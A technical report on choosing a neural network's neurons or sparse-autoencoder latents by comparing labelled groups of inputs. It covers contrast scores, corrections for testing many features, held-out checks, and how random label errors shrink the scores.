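# Selecting a model's features by comparing labelled groups: dependence on label quality, and limits compared with unsupervised interpretability

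## What it means to select features by comparing labelled groups

Selecting features by comparing labelled groups is a way to find the internal parts of a neural network that relate to a given concept. A researcher collects inputs that contain the concept and inputs that lack it, runs the network on both groups, and keeps the parts whose activity differs most. The method belongs to interpretability, the study of what happens inside trained networks. Most of the work described here applies it to language models, which generate text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. The method takes little compute and needs no prior theory of how the network works. It does need labels, which assign each input to a group, and it can select parts that respond to any difference between the groups, including differences the researcher didn't intend.

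### Activations, neurons and features

A language model passes text through a stack of layers. At each layer it holds a vector for each token, often several thousand numbers long, which the next layer reads and modifies. These numbers are the model's activations. They change with the input, while the model's weights stay fixed after training. A token's activations depend only on that token and the ones before it. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) gives the example of "The bar closes at 4" and "The bar is made of metal". The activations at "bar" are the same in both sentences, because the words that distinguish the two meanings come later. It therefore matters which token's activations one records.

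A "feature" here is any quantity inside the network that a researcher can score separately. The obvious candidate is the neuron, a single hidden unit in a layer, but many neurons are "polysemantic", meaning that they respond to several unrelated things rather than tracking one concept. In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata recalls the most famous case, a neuron in an image model that responded both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) show a neuron in the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that adds "John" to the model's output in two unrelated settings, one about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and one about the author of the fourth Gospel.

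The usual explanation is superposition. A model must represent more concepts than it has neurons, so it stores each concept as a direction, which is a particular combination of many neurons. These directions overlap a little, so each neuron takes part in many concepts. The overlap does little harm as long as a given text involves only a few concepts at once.

Researchers now dispute how far this account holds. Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neurons in Qwen3-32B have one main function, counting a neuron's positive and negative activations separately, and regards superposition as a misreading of the early evidence. Shone and Dunlap accept that a neuron often activates on unrelated inputs, but found that it contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron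 Basis* that neurons are as sparse a set of features as those a sparse autoencoder learns. Comparing labelled groups works the same way with neurons as with autoencoder features.

### Sparse autoencoders and latents

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, smaller network that researchers train on a model's activations. It rebuilds each activation vector from a few active units out of a very large set. Each of those units is a latent. Write x for the activation vector and z for the vector of latent activations. In the version that Jørgensen and Hansen use, the SAE consists of an encoder and a decoder, and training minimises a loss:

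Encoder: z = σ(xE + b)

Decoder: x̂ = zD + c

Loss: L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₀

Training adjusts the matrices E and D and the constant vectors b and c. The function σ keeps a latent's value if it reaches a threshold learned for that latent, and otherwise sets it to zero. The first term of the loss measures how far the reconstruction x̂ is from the original x. The second counts the nonzero latents, and λ sets how much each one adds to the loss. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe two common variants. One penalises the sum of the latents' absolute values, and the other drops the penalty and keeps only the K largest latents for each input.

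The vector z has many more entries than x. Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, includes versions with about 16,000, 131,000 and one million latents. Each latent has a column in E, which determines when it becomes active, and a row in D, which is the direction it contributes to the reconstruction. If dᵢ is the row for latent i, the decoder equation is the weighted sum x̂ = c + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …, where nearly all the zᵢ are zero.

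Nothing in the loss refers to a concept, so latents come out of training with numbers and no names. To get a name, researchers usually show a language model some texts on which a latent is strongly active next to some on which it is not, and ask what the first set has in common. The answer is the latent's description. (Whether latents correspond to anything the model itself uses is a separate and contested matter.)

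### The procedure in four steps

1. Collect two groups of inputs, a positive group that has the concept and a negative group that lacks it.
2. Run the model on every input and record the activation of every feature.
3. Give each feature a contrast score, a number for how much its activation differs between the groups.
4. Rank the features by score and keep the top few.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, applied this method to 113 sets of labelled texts. In one of the simplest, English sentences are labelled by whether they contain the phrase "living room". The researchers ran the sentences through Gemma-2-9B, recorded the activations at the last token, where the model has processed the whole sentence, and passed them through an SAE with 131,000 latents. Their contrast score was the mean difference, a latent's average activation over the positive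 sentences minus its average over the negative ones. They ranked latents by the absolute value of this score, so a latent that is less active when the phrase is present can rank as high as one that is more active.

Other studies make different choices at steps 2 and 3. Instead of a feature's value at the end of a text, they can use its highest activation anywhere in the text or the share of tokens on which it is active. There are also several contrast scores besides the mean difference. One of them, AUROC, is also used to judge the result. It is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example gets a higher value than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 0.5 means the feature does no better than chance, and 1.0 means every positive example gets a higher value than every negative one.

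As one would hope, the eight latents with the largest mean differences on the living-room sentences included number 122774, described as "mentions of living rooms or parlors in houses or apartments". It reached an AUROC of 1.0 on held-out sentences of the same kind. Another of the eight, with a description about indoor spaces and times of day, reached 0.87. But the eight also included a latent for technical terms from computing and engineering, at 0.92, and one for laboratory equipment, at 0.73. Those two descriptions may be poor, or the two groups of sentences may differ in something besides living rooms. The scores alone are not enough to distinguish these possibilities.

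### A list, a direction and a probe

Besides ranking single features, a researcher can use two labelled groups to compute a direction. Subtracting the negative group's average activation vector from the positive group's gives one vector that points from "concept absent" to "concept present". This method doesn't require an SAE or pick out individual features.

A probe is a simple classifier that predicts the label from activations. The usual kind converts a weighted sum of the activations into a probability, and training adjusts the weights to fit the labels as well as possible. The weights also form a direction, but it generally differs from the difference of means. For example, a model might have just two activations, where the first is the strength of the concept plus a random disturbance and the second is the disturbance alone. The group averages differ only in the first, so the difference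 of means points along (1, 0), and a ranking of single features puts the second one last. A good probe uses (1, −1), because subtracting the second activation cancels the disturbance. When both groups follow bell-shaped distributions with the same covariance matrix Σ, the best linear probe is Σ⁻¹ times the difference of means, so the two directions coincide only under special conditions, such as when the activations are uncorrelated and equally variable.

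A probe can give weight to activations unrelated to the concept. Jørgensen and Hansen apply the same reasoning inside the SAE. They take a latent's direction from the decoder because the encoder's weights are used for detection and may reflect more than the signal of interest.

The difference affects steering in practice. Steering means changing a model's behaviour by adding or removing a direction in its activations while it runs. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, for example, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) compute the steering vector as the average difference in activations between answers that show a behaviour and answers that don't. For honesty, the question might be whether the sky is often blue, with "Yes" as the positive answer and "No" as the negative. They then add a multiple of that vector to the activations at one layer as the model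 responds to new questions. With an SAE, one can instead fix a single latent at a high value. Anthropic did something like this to produce a chatbot that brought the Golden Gate Bridge into its responses.

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, built all three products from the same 500 concepts, each with 144 training texts, half of them positive. From the list, they kept only the latent with the highest AUROC. They tested each product on detecting the concept in new texts and on steering the model towards it. For steering, another language model rated the output for fluency, relevance to the instruction and presence of the concept.

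| Product | Detection (mean AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Trained probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Single best latent | 0.917 | 0.157 |

The probe and the difference of means score almost the same at detection, but at steering the probe scores less than half as much as the difference of means. One reason may be that steering with the probe also shifts activations that the concept doesn't affect, as adding (1, −1) shifts the second number in the two-activation example. None of the steering scores is high, and Jørgensen and Hansen later got much better steering from latents selected another way.

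One product can also be an input to another. Kantamneni and colleagues used the ranking mainly as a filter, keeping the top 16 or 128 latents and training a probe on only those.

### Mean differences as coordinates

When the features are latents, ranking them by mean difference amounts to computing the difference of means in latent space and finding its largest coordinates. This difference, Δ, is the positive group's average latent vector minus the negative group's. Its i-th coordinate, Δᵢ, is the mean difference of latent i, the same number that step 3 assigns.

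The decoder carries this over to the model's own activations. Apart from the constant c, which cancels in the subtraction, the decoder is linear, so

(average x, positive group) − (average x, negative group) = Δ₁d₁ + Δ₂d₂ + … + r

where r is the difference between the two groups' average reconstruction errors, the part of the contrast that the SAE fails to capture. Suppose one latent averages 6 on living-room sentences and 1 on the others, a second averages 2 and 4, and no other latent differs. The difference of means is then 5d₁ − 2d₂ + r. The direction is the whole sum, and the list consists of its largest terms.

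A short list leaves out r and all the small terms, which may add up to a good deal if there are hundreds of them. The encoder is not linear, so one can't recover Δ by running the difference of means through it. The equation also holds only when each text is represented by the activations of one token or an average over its tokens. If one instead takes each latent's maximum over the text, different latents may peak at different tokens, and their values then don't come from a single activation vector.

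### Labels and descriptions

In this literature the word "label" has two meanings, sometimes within one paper. Kantamneni and colleagues use "label noise" for wrong marks on the training texts and "labeled latents" for latents that have a description. In *AxBench* both the example texts and the latents are "labelled". In this report, "label" always means a mark on an example, and "description" means the text attached to a latent.

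Searching latents' descriptions and comparing labelled groups can fail independently. On a task about whether a place is in Italy, Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent that matched the labels almost perfectly (AUROC 0.989) but was described as "names of researchers and scientific authors". A search of the descriptions for Italy would have missed this latent, which the comparison of labelled groups found easily.

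Jørgensen and Hansen use labels to select and describe latents from SAEs that were trained without labels. Their labels are the tags, such as "baseball", that users put on their posts in eleven Stack Exchange forums. They measure how well each latent's activity predicts each tag, and the tag that fits a latent well becomes its description. The SAEs came from Gemma Scope, and Jørgensen and Hansen call an SAE a set of linear probes without known labels. The study therefore combines an unsupervised dictionary of latents with supervised selection from it.

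Features can also be selected without labels. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) picked neurons by reading each one's description, the passages that activate it most, and what it adds to the model's output. By contrast, computing a probe or a difference of means requires labelled examples.

The effect of a wrong label depends on where the method uses labels. Mislabelling a living-room sentence leaves all 131,000 latents unchanged and can change only which eight rank highest. The same mistake in the training set of a probe or a difference of means shifts the direction itself.

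## How each feature is scored and which ones are kept

A contrast score needs one number per latent for each example, but an SAE gives a separate number for every token at every layer. A researcher has to choose a layer and a way of summarising tokens before comparing any groups. These choices affect which latents are kept, as do the score and the cutoff for the ranked list.

### From a text to one number per latent

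A latent for a given concept may exist at one layer but not another. Bonnet-Guerrini, Ioannou-Nikolaides and colleagues (2026), in *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model*, trained SAEs on a network that estimates the direction of neutrinos from flashes of light in Antarctic ice. They found a latent that tracked depth in the detector at layer 2, with an AUROC of 0.986, but none at the last layer. Studies of language models mostly use layers near the middle. For example, Kantamneni and colleagues chose layer 20 of 42 in Gemma-2-9B because ordinary probes did best there.

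The next choice is which tokens to use. Suppose a latent has the values 0, 6, 0 and 0 on the four tokens of a text. Its value at the last token is 0, its average is 1.5 and its maximum is 6. The last token is a sensible choice if the model carries the concept forward to the end of the text, but it misses a latent that is active only on the relevant word. An average includes that latent, but its score shrinks as the text gets longer. Averaging also hides detail. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, averaged over passages of about 500 tokens to find neurons for particular languages, and noted that this can't distinguish a neuron for French nouns from one for French verbs.

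The maximum picks up any single strong activation in the text, including an accidental one. If a latent is active on a random 1% of tokens for reasons unrelated to the concept, a 64-token passage has a 47% chance of containing at least one such token, and a 512-token passage has a 99% chance. Two groups of texts that differ in length will therefore differ in their maxima. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) uses the maximum but cuts its texts into 64-token pieces.

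Encoding should come before averaging, because the encoder sets small values to zero. For example, if a latent has a threshold of 5 and its pre-threshold values on two tokens are 8 and 0, encoding first gives an average of 4. Averaging first also gives 4, but the encoder then sets it to 0 because it is below the threshold.

### Five contrast scores

For one latent, let m₊ and m₋ be its average values in the positive and negative groups, s₊ and s₋ its standard deviations, f₊ and f₋ the shares of examples on which it is active, and n₊ and n₋ the group sizes.

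Absolute mean difference: |m₊ − m₋|

Standardised mean difference: d = (m₊ − m₋) / s, where s² = [(n₊ − 1)s₊² + (n₋ − 1)s₋²] / (n₊ + n₋ − 2)

Difference in firing frequency: f₊ − f₋

AUROC: (pairs in which the positive example is higher + ½ × tied pairs) / (n₊n₋)

Mutual information: the sum of p(z, y) log₂[p(z, y) / (p(z)p(y))] over all activation values z and labels y

The mean difference favours latents with large values. A latent that typically reaches 40 can outrank one that typically reaches 1, even if it separates the groups far less well. However, the mean difference takes almost no computing, and *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models* (2021) used it to rank neurons without training a probe.

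The standardised difference, also known as Cohen's d, divides the gap between the group means by the typical spread within a group. It doesn't change if all of a latent's values are multiplied by ten. Two other scores rank latents in the same order as |d|. One is the F-statistic from analysis of variance, which for two groups equals d² × n₊n₋/(n₊ + n₋). *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments* (Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues, 2026) uses the other, which rescales each latent to an overall standard deviation of 1 and then takes the absolute mean difference. With groups of equal size, the result is very close to |d|/√(1 + d²/4), which always rises with |d|.

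Firing frequency counts how often a latent is active and ignores how strongly, so it can't distinguish the groups using latents that are active on every example. Ma and colleagues use a ratio instead of a difference, (f₊ + 0.01)/(f₋ + 0.01), where the 0.01 prevents division by zero. The ratio ranks latents higher than a difference would if they are rare in both groups but much rarer in the negative one.

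AUROC uses only the order of the values, so one extreme activation counts no more than a moderate one. An AUROC below 0.5 means the latent is lower in the positive group, and 0.1 is as informative as 0.9. Multiplying AUROC by n₊n₋ gives the U statistic of the Mann–Whitney test, whose p-value is the probability of a result at least this far from 0.5 if the labels had nothing to do with the latent. Ties matter especially for sparse latents, because every example on which the latent is inactive has the value zero. The formula that Ma and colleagues print counts only the pairs in which the positive example is strictly higher. Applied literally, it would give a latent that is almost never active a score near zero instead of 0.5, which means chance.

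Mutual information measures how much information, in bits, a latent's activation provides about the label, whatever the shape of the relationship. Suppose a latent's activation is always 5 in the positive group, while in the negative group it is 0 half the time and 10 the other half. Its mean difference is 0 and its AUROC is 0.5, yet its value determines the label completely. If the groups are the same size, the mutual information is 1 bit, the maximum. But calculating it requires estimating probabilities from a limited number of continuous values, which is slow and adds error.

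### Three latents, three rankings

Consider three latents and two groups of equal size.

- Latent A has the value 1 in 90% of positives and 10% of negatives, and is otherwise 0.
- Latent B has the value 40 in 5% of positives, and is otherwise 0.
- Latent C is always active. Its values follow a bell curve around 10.5 in positives and around 10 in negatives, with a standard deviation of 0.25 in both.

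The mean differences are 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 for A, 0.05 × 40 = 2 for B and 10.5 − 10 = 0.5 for C.

The standardised difference d is 0.8/0.3 = 2.67 for A, which has a standard deviation of √(0.9 × 0.1) = 0.3 in both groups. B has a standard deviation of 40 × √(0.05 × 0.95) = 8.72 in positives and 0 in negatives. The pooled value is √(8.72²/2) = 6.16, so d = 2/6.16 = 0.32. For C, d = 0.5/0.25 = 2.

AUROC is the probability that a random positive example has a higher activation than a random negative one, with ties counted as half. On latent A, the positive is higher when it is at 1 and the negative is at 0, which has probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. They tie at 1 with probability 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 and tie at 0 with the same probability, so the score is 0.81 + ½ × 0.18 = 0.90. On B, the positive is higher 5% of the time and they tie the other 95%, so the score is 0.05 + 0.475 = 0.525. On C, the difference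 between a random positive and a random negative has mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.25 × √2 = 0.354. The score is the probability that this difference exceeds zero, which equals the probability that a standard normal variable is below 0.5/0.354 = 1.41, or 0.92.

| Latent | Mean difference | Standardised difference | Firing frequency | AUROC | Mutual information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
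| A | 0.8 | **2.67** | **0.80** | 0.90 | **0.53** |
| B | **2.0** | 0.32 | 0.05 | 0.525 | 0.03 |
| C | 0.5 | 2.00 | 0.00 | **0.92** | 0.49 |

The mean difference ranks the latents B, A, C; the standardised difference ranks them A, C, B; and AUROC ranks them C, A, B. All three orders are valid. B is a poor detector because it misses 95% of positives, but whenever it is active the example is positive, so it might respond to one narrow form of the concept. C is active on every example and separates the groups well through a small shift in its activation, but such a latent is hard to describe in words. A is probably what most people mean by "the" latent for a concept.

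Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues found a case in which averages mislead. When they grouped events by brightness, the average value of latent 973 in their SAE rose almost steadily from group to group, but the rank correlation between the latent and brightness across individual events was only 0.05.

In practice the scores often agree better than in this example. Gurnee and colleagues compared several of them on over 100 concepts in seven language models, training a small probe on the neurons selected by each score. They judged the probes on new examples by F1, which combines the share of flagged examples that are positive with the share of positives that are flagged. Probes on a single neuron reached 0.83 whether the neuron was selected by mean difference, F-statistic or mutual information, against 0.57 for a random neuron. The mean difference took 0.3 seconds and mutual information took 32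 seconds. But the comparison favours the mean difference, because the researchers first used it to narrow each layer to 1,024 neurons, and a neuron like the 0, 5 and 10 example above would rarely be kept. Ma and colleagues also found substantial overlap between the top 100 latents by Cohen's d, AUROC and frequency ratio in Gemma-3-4B-Instruct, but they too filtered first, requiring minimum values of both d and AUROC for the AUROC and frequency-ratio lists.

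### Thousands of tests at once

The simplest rule is to keep a fixed number of the top-scoring latents. Kantamneni and colleagues kept 16 or 128, and Ma and colleagues kept 100. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) kept 300 from SAEs with 16,384 to 131,072 latents, then filtered them by their effect on the model's output. A fixed number means that latents are kept even when none is related to the concept.

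A significance test can give an empty list, but it needs a correction for the number of latents tested. If none of 131,072 latents is related to the labels, about 131 will still pass a threshold of p < 0.001 by chance, which is more than most of the lists above contain.

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. With 131,072 latents, keeping the chance of any false positive below 5% requires p < 0.05/131,072, or about 0.0000004, for each latent. The correction works however the latents are correlated, but it misses many real differences when the groups are small.

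The Benjamini–Hochberg correction instead limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the latents kept, to a chosen rate q. It sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most kq/m, and keeps the first k latents. For example, if q = 0.05 and five latents have p-values of 0.001, 0.012, 0.025, 0.041 and 0.60, the thresholds are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05. The third p-value is the last one under its threshold, so the correction keeps the first three latents. Bonferroni would apply the 0.01 threshold to all five and keep only the first. The Benjamini–Hochberg guarantee holds when the tests are independent and under some kinds of positive correlation.

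Yu and Olson (2026), in *VFUSE*, applied this correction when testing whether models that design and fold proteins have latents that respond to hazardous proteins, such as toxins. They collected virulent proteins and harmless ones of similar length (n = 275) and ran them through the design model RFdiffusion3. For each of 12,288 latents, they averaged the activation over the protein and the steps of the design process, computed the AUROC and ran a Mann–Whitney test. At q = 0.05, about 70 latents passed at block 6 of 18 and about 340 at block 12.

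Without a correction, a threshold of p < 0.05 would let through about 614 of 12,288 unrelated latents. Bonferroni would require p < 0.000004. With 340 latents kept, the Benjamini–Hochberg limit is 340 × 0.05/12,288, or about 0.0014, which is 340 times more lenient. However, up to 17 of the 340 may be false positives on average, and the procedure does not identify which. This seems acceptable for an audit that goes on to examine each latent, but a researcher who intends to rely on one latent has more reason to use Bonferroni.

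The best latent at block 12 had an AUROC of 0.819 (0.84 in the abstract) and an adjusted p-value of about 10⁻¹³, so chance is not a plausible explanation. A more serious worry is that proteins from one evolutionary family resemble each other, so a latent that responds to a family with many toxins will separate the groups without responding to hazard itself. Yu and Olson tested for this with probes. They grouped proteins that shared at least 30% of their sequence and kept each group entirely in the training set or the test set. With this grouping, the AUROC of a probe on the model's own activations at block 6 fell from 0.722 to 0.592, and that of a probe on latents at block 12 fell from 0.877 to 0.817. They do not describe grouping related proteins in the tests of single latents. Those tests assume independent examples, so their p-values are probably too small.

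With enough examples, even a small difference between the groups gives a small p-value. Latent B is active on about 5% of positives and no negatives, so with 100 examples in each group it should be active on five positives. If the labels were random, all five would land in the positive group about 3% of the time, so B fails any serious correction for multiple comparisons. With 1,000 in each group, the expected number is 50, and the chance that all of them land in the positive group is below one in 10¹⁵. B now passes easily, but its AUROC is still 0.525. Ma and colleagues therefore required latents on their AUROC and frequency-ratio lists to have a d of at least 0.3 and an AUROC of at least 0.6, as well as a Bonferroni-corrected p-value of at most 0.01. With about 1,000 texts per group, a latent without many ties meets the p-value threshold at an AUROC of roughly 0.56, so the minimums for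 d and AUROC do most of the filtering.

These corrections treat each latent separately, so a latent can pass merely because it correlates with another that tracks the label. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, addressed this with knockoffs. A knockoff is an artificial copy of a latent that has the same correlations with the other latents but no link of its own to the label. Enkhbayar trained a single probe on all the latents and their copies, and kept a latent only if its weight exceeded its copy's by a large enough margin. On 4,096 film-review sentences labelled by sentiment, 129 of 512 latents passed at a false discovery rate of 10%.

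The other 75% may still carry relevant signal, although Enkhbayar concludes that they don't. A latent may fail because the sample is small or because a similar latent received the weight in the probe instead. The copies are also built for bell-shaped activations, whereas latents are mostly zero. Enkhbayar tested only the 512 most active of the SAE's 32,768 latents, because the method needs more examples than latents. This filter ignores the labels, so it doesn't bias the test. A researcher who first filters by mean difference has used the labels and has to correct for the full number of latents, not just the ones that remain.

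### Choosing and judging on different examples

The highest-scoring latent ranks first partly because it separates the labelled groups well and partly by chance. The chance part doesn't carry over to new examples, so the score used for selection overstates the latent's quality.

If a latent is unrelated to the labels and has few tied values, its AUROC varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of √[(n₊ + n₋ + 1)/(12n₊n₋)], which is 0.058 with 50 examples per group. The highest of 131,072 independent draws from a bell curve is typically about 4.4 standard deviations above the mean, so the best of 131,072 unrelated latents will have an AUROC of about 0.75 on the examples used to choose it, and 0.5 on new ones. With 500 examples per group, its AUROC on the examples used to choose it falls to about 0.58. The maximum is less extreme when latents are correlated or rarely active, but trying several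 layers and SAEs raises it by adding more draws.

The remedy is to select latents on some examples and evaluate them on others. Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues split a million events five ways: 75% to train the SAE, 10% to check its reconstructions, 7% to find candidate latents, 6% to validate them, and 2% to test their effects on the network. Their best latent, which responds to bright events with little noise, scored 0.911 on the validation events. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) compares selection by activation with selection by estimated effect on the output, using 7,063 prompts to choose latents and 1,755 others to evaluate them. When there are too few examples for a fixed split, cross-validation can rotate the held-out part, as long as the latents are ranked from scratch in each round. If they are ranked once on all the data and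 only the final probe is cross-validated, the held-out labels can influence which latents are chosen.

Shuffling the labels shows how high the best latent's score can get by chance. One randomly reassigns the labels to the examples, rescores every latent and records the highest score. After 1,000 shuffles, the 50th-highest of these maxima is a threshold that the best latent would exceed only about 5% of the time by chance. Shuffling leaves the activations unchanged, so the threshold accounts for ties and correlations between latents. If the examples come in families, whole families have to swap labels together.

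A latent above this threshold has a real link to the label, but not necessarily to the intended concept, because shuffling the labels also breaks their link to any unintended difference between the groups. *Look Before You Steer* also uses 1,000 shuffles, but it shuffles geometric measurements among the latents rather than labels. This tests whether the measurements predict how well a latent steers the model, not whether the 300 latents differ between the groups by more than chance.

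Repeated subsampling tests whether the same latents would rank highest with slightly different examples. One draws a subset, such as half of the examples, many times, ranks the latents each time and counts how often each makes the list. Latent B's rank would be unstable. In a sample of 40 positives it is active on two on average, but there is a 13% chance (0.95⁴⁰) that it is active on none, which would drop it from the top of the ranking by mean difference to the bottom. The ranks of latents A and C would hardly change. Feldman and colleagues do something similar with probes. They keep between 16 and 256 latents by mean difference, fit a series of probes and rank each latent by its median position across the fits. A latent with a stable rank may still be irrelevant, because an unintended difference that runs through the whole dataset will appear in every subsample.

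### What a short list leaves out

In *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared short lists of SAE latents with the full set for detecting toxic text in five languages. For the full set, they summed each latent over the tokens of a text, set the sum to 1 if it exceeded 1 and to 0 otherwise, and trained a probe on all the latents. For the short lists, they kept the 10, 20 or 50 latents with the largest absolute mean difference. They also trained a probe on the model's own activations at the last token. The scores below are F1 averaged over the toxic and non-toxic classes, for texts in their original languages, and include cases where the probe was trained on one language and tested on another.

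| Model and layer | All latents, as 0 or 1 | Top 10 latents | Model's own activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 9 | 0.759 | 0.72 | 0.772 |
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 20 | 0.794 | 0.76 | 0.792 |
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 31 | 0.766 | 0.79 | 0.765 |
| Gemma-2-9B-IT, layer 9 | 0.754 | 0.72 | 0.755 |
| Gemma-2-9B-IT, layer 20 | 0.784 | 0.74 | 0.770 |
| Gemma-2-9B-IT, layer 31 | 0.751 | 0.77 | 0.755 |

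The short list scores three or four points lower at layers 9 and 20 and about two points higher at layer 31. Lists of 20 and 50 latents score the same as the list of 10 to two decimal places, so adding the next 40 latents ranked by mean difference does not recover the lost points.

In their summary, Gallifant and colleagues write that the short lists consistently lag behind, but also that the short lists do better on average and vary less. The table supports the first statement more than the second, with an average of 0.77 for all latents and 0.75 for the top 10. In a separate comparison with training sets of different sizes, they report a wider gap, 0.85 to 0.90 for all latents against 0.75 to 0.80 for the short lists. Some of the difference may come from converting the values to 0 and 1, which they describe only for the full set. This conversion removes differences in scale, which are the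 main weakness of the mean difference.

The full probe's 20 most important latents differed from the top 20 by mean difference, and the overlap between the two lists disappeared with more training data. A probe that uses a short list of latents can therefore classify nearly as well as one that uses the full set, even when the two rely on different latents.

A ranking scores each latent alone, so two latents that respond to the same thing will both rank high, though the second adds little. A latent that is useful only in combination with others will rank low. The results of Gurnee and colleagues fit this. When they used a single neuron, choosing it by mean difference gave a higher F1 (0.832) than choosing it by its weight in a probe trained on many neurons together (0.818). When they used eight, the probe weights gave the higher F1 (0.906, compared with 0.890).

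## What random label errors do to the scores

Checks with held-out examples and shuffled labels guard against features ranking highly by chance, but they don't detect wrong labels, because the same labeller usually marked the held-out examples too. If the labeller's errors are random, one can still calculate their exact effect on most contrast scores.

### Two mixed groups

Let P be the distribution of examples that truly have the concept and Q the distribution of those that truly lack it. With label errors, a researcher sees two mixtures instead:

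Observed positive group = (1 − α)P + αQ

Observed negative group = βP + (1 − β)Q

The contamination rate α is the share of the positive group that is truly negative, and β is the share of the negative group that is truly positive. Scott, Blanchard and Handy set out this mutual contamination model in 2013, and *Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise* (Blanchard, Flaska and colleagues, 2016) extended it. The motivating example is distinguishing neutrons from gamma rays with a detector. A gamma-ray source gives an almost pure sample, but fission releases gamma rays along with neutrons, so perhaps half of the "neutron" sample, the positive group, is gamma rays. Even with no labelling mistakes, β is close to 0 and α is around 0.5.

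The model and all the formulas below assume that, within each true class, every example is equally likely to be mislabelled. The term αQ therefore represents the wrong members of the positive group as a random sample of all true negatives. A labeller who mistakes hotel lobbies for living rooms breaks this assumption, because the wrong members are then mostly lobbies.

### The two shrinkage formulas

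Suppose a latent's average activation is μ₊ over true positives and μ₋ over true negatives. The observed averages are

m₊ = (1 − α)μ₊ + αμ₋

m₋ = βμ₊ + (1 − β)μ₋

and subtracting the second from the first gives

m₊ − m₋ = (1 − α − β)(μ₊ − μ₋).

The factor is the same for every latent because α and β describe the groups, not the latents. It also applies to differences in firing frequency, since firing frequency is the average of a quantity that is 1 when the latent is active and 0 otherwise. The formula also holds for whole activation vectors, so the difference of means gets shorter but keeps its direction. *Understanding and Mitigating Dataset Corruption in LLM Steering* (Anderson, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) found about the same in language models, where swapped labels shortened the vector and barely changed its direction.

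For AUROC, contamination creates four kinds of pairs.

| Member of the positive group is truly | Member of the negative group is truly | Share of pairs | Chance that the first is higher (ties count half) |
|---|---|---|---|
| positive | negative | (1 − α)(1 − β) | true AUROC |
| positive | positive | (1 − α)β | ½ |
| negative | negative | α(1 − β) | ½ |
| negative | positive | αβ | 1 − true AUROC |

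Multiplying the last two columns and adding up the rows gives

observed AUROC = (1 − α − β) × true AUROC + (α + β)/2.

Under this formula, AUROC's distance from 0.5 shrinks by the same factor as the mean difference. Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues proved the formula in *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation* (2015), and Xie, Liu and colleagues gave the short proof by pairs in *Weakly Supervised AUC Optimization* (2023).

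With 20% contamination on both sides the factor is 0.6. The three latents from the previous section then score as follows.

| Latent | Mean difference, correct labels | Mean difference, 20% wrong | AUROC, correct labels | AUROC, 20% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.90 | 0.74 |
| B | 2.0 | 1.2 | 0.525 | 0.515 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.92 | 0.75 |

With unlimited data, random label errors don't change how each score ranks any set of latents, as long as α + β is below 1. The ratio of firing frequencies that Ma and colleagues used also keeps its ranking, although the errors don't scale every ratio by the same factor. If the true ratio is R, the observed one is [(1 − α)R + α]/[βR + (1 − β)], which rises with R but never exceeds (1 − α)/β. At 20% contamination, the observed ratio stays below 4 even for a latent that fires a hundred times as often in true positives as in true negatives.

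When α + β equals 1, the two observed groups have the same distribution and no method can tell them apart. When the sum is above 1, every mean difference changes sign and every AUROC moves to the other side of 0.5. A ranking by absolute mean difference would still list the same latents, but a researcher who used them for steering would push the model in the wrong direction. As Blanchard and colleagues point out, the observed groups cannot reveal this, because swapping the names of the two classes fits the data equally well. A few examples with labels known to be correct would show whether the signs are reversed. The sum can stay below 1 even when 90% of the positive group is mislabelled, provided that less than 10% of the negative group is.

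### Missed features and larger samples

Random label errors make a fixed threshold harder to reach. Ma and colleagues set a minimum AUROC of 0.6. With 20% contamination in each group, a latent needs a true AUROC of 0.5 + 0.1/0.6 = 0.67 to reach that minimum. With 40% in each group, it needs a true AUROC of 1.0, which means separating the correctly labelled groups perfectly.

Random errors also make real differences harder to tell from chance. With n examples in each group, the standard error of a mean difference is about √[(s₊² + s₋²)/n]. Contamination shrinks the difference but leaves the standard error roughly unchanged, so getting the same precision relative to the size of the difference takes about 1/(1 − α − β)² times as many examples. That is 1.2 times as many with 5% contamination in each group, 2.8 times with 20%, 6.3 times with 30% and 25 times with 40%.

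The same square appears in results about classifiers. Scott and Zhang (2020), in *Learning from Label Proportions*, bounded the error of a classifier trained on two contaminated groups. Sample size and contamination appear together in their bound as n(1 − α − β)². Cannings, Fan and Samworth (2018), in *Classification with imperfect training labels*, studied the nearest-neighbour classifier, which picks the most common label among the most similar training examples. If each label flips with probability ρ, the main variance term in its excess error grows by a factor of 1/(1 − 2ρ)², which is again 2.8 when ρ is 20%.

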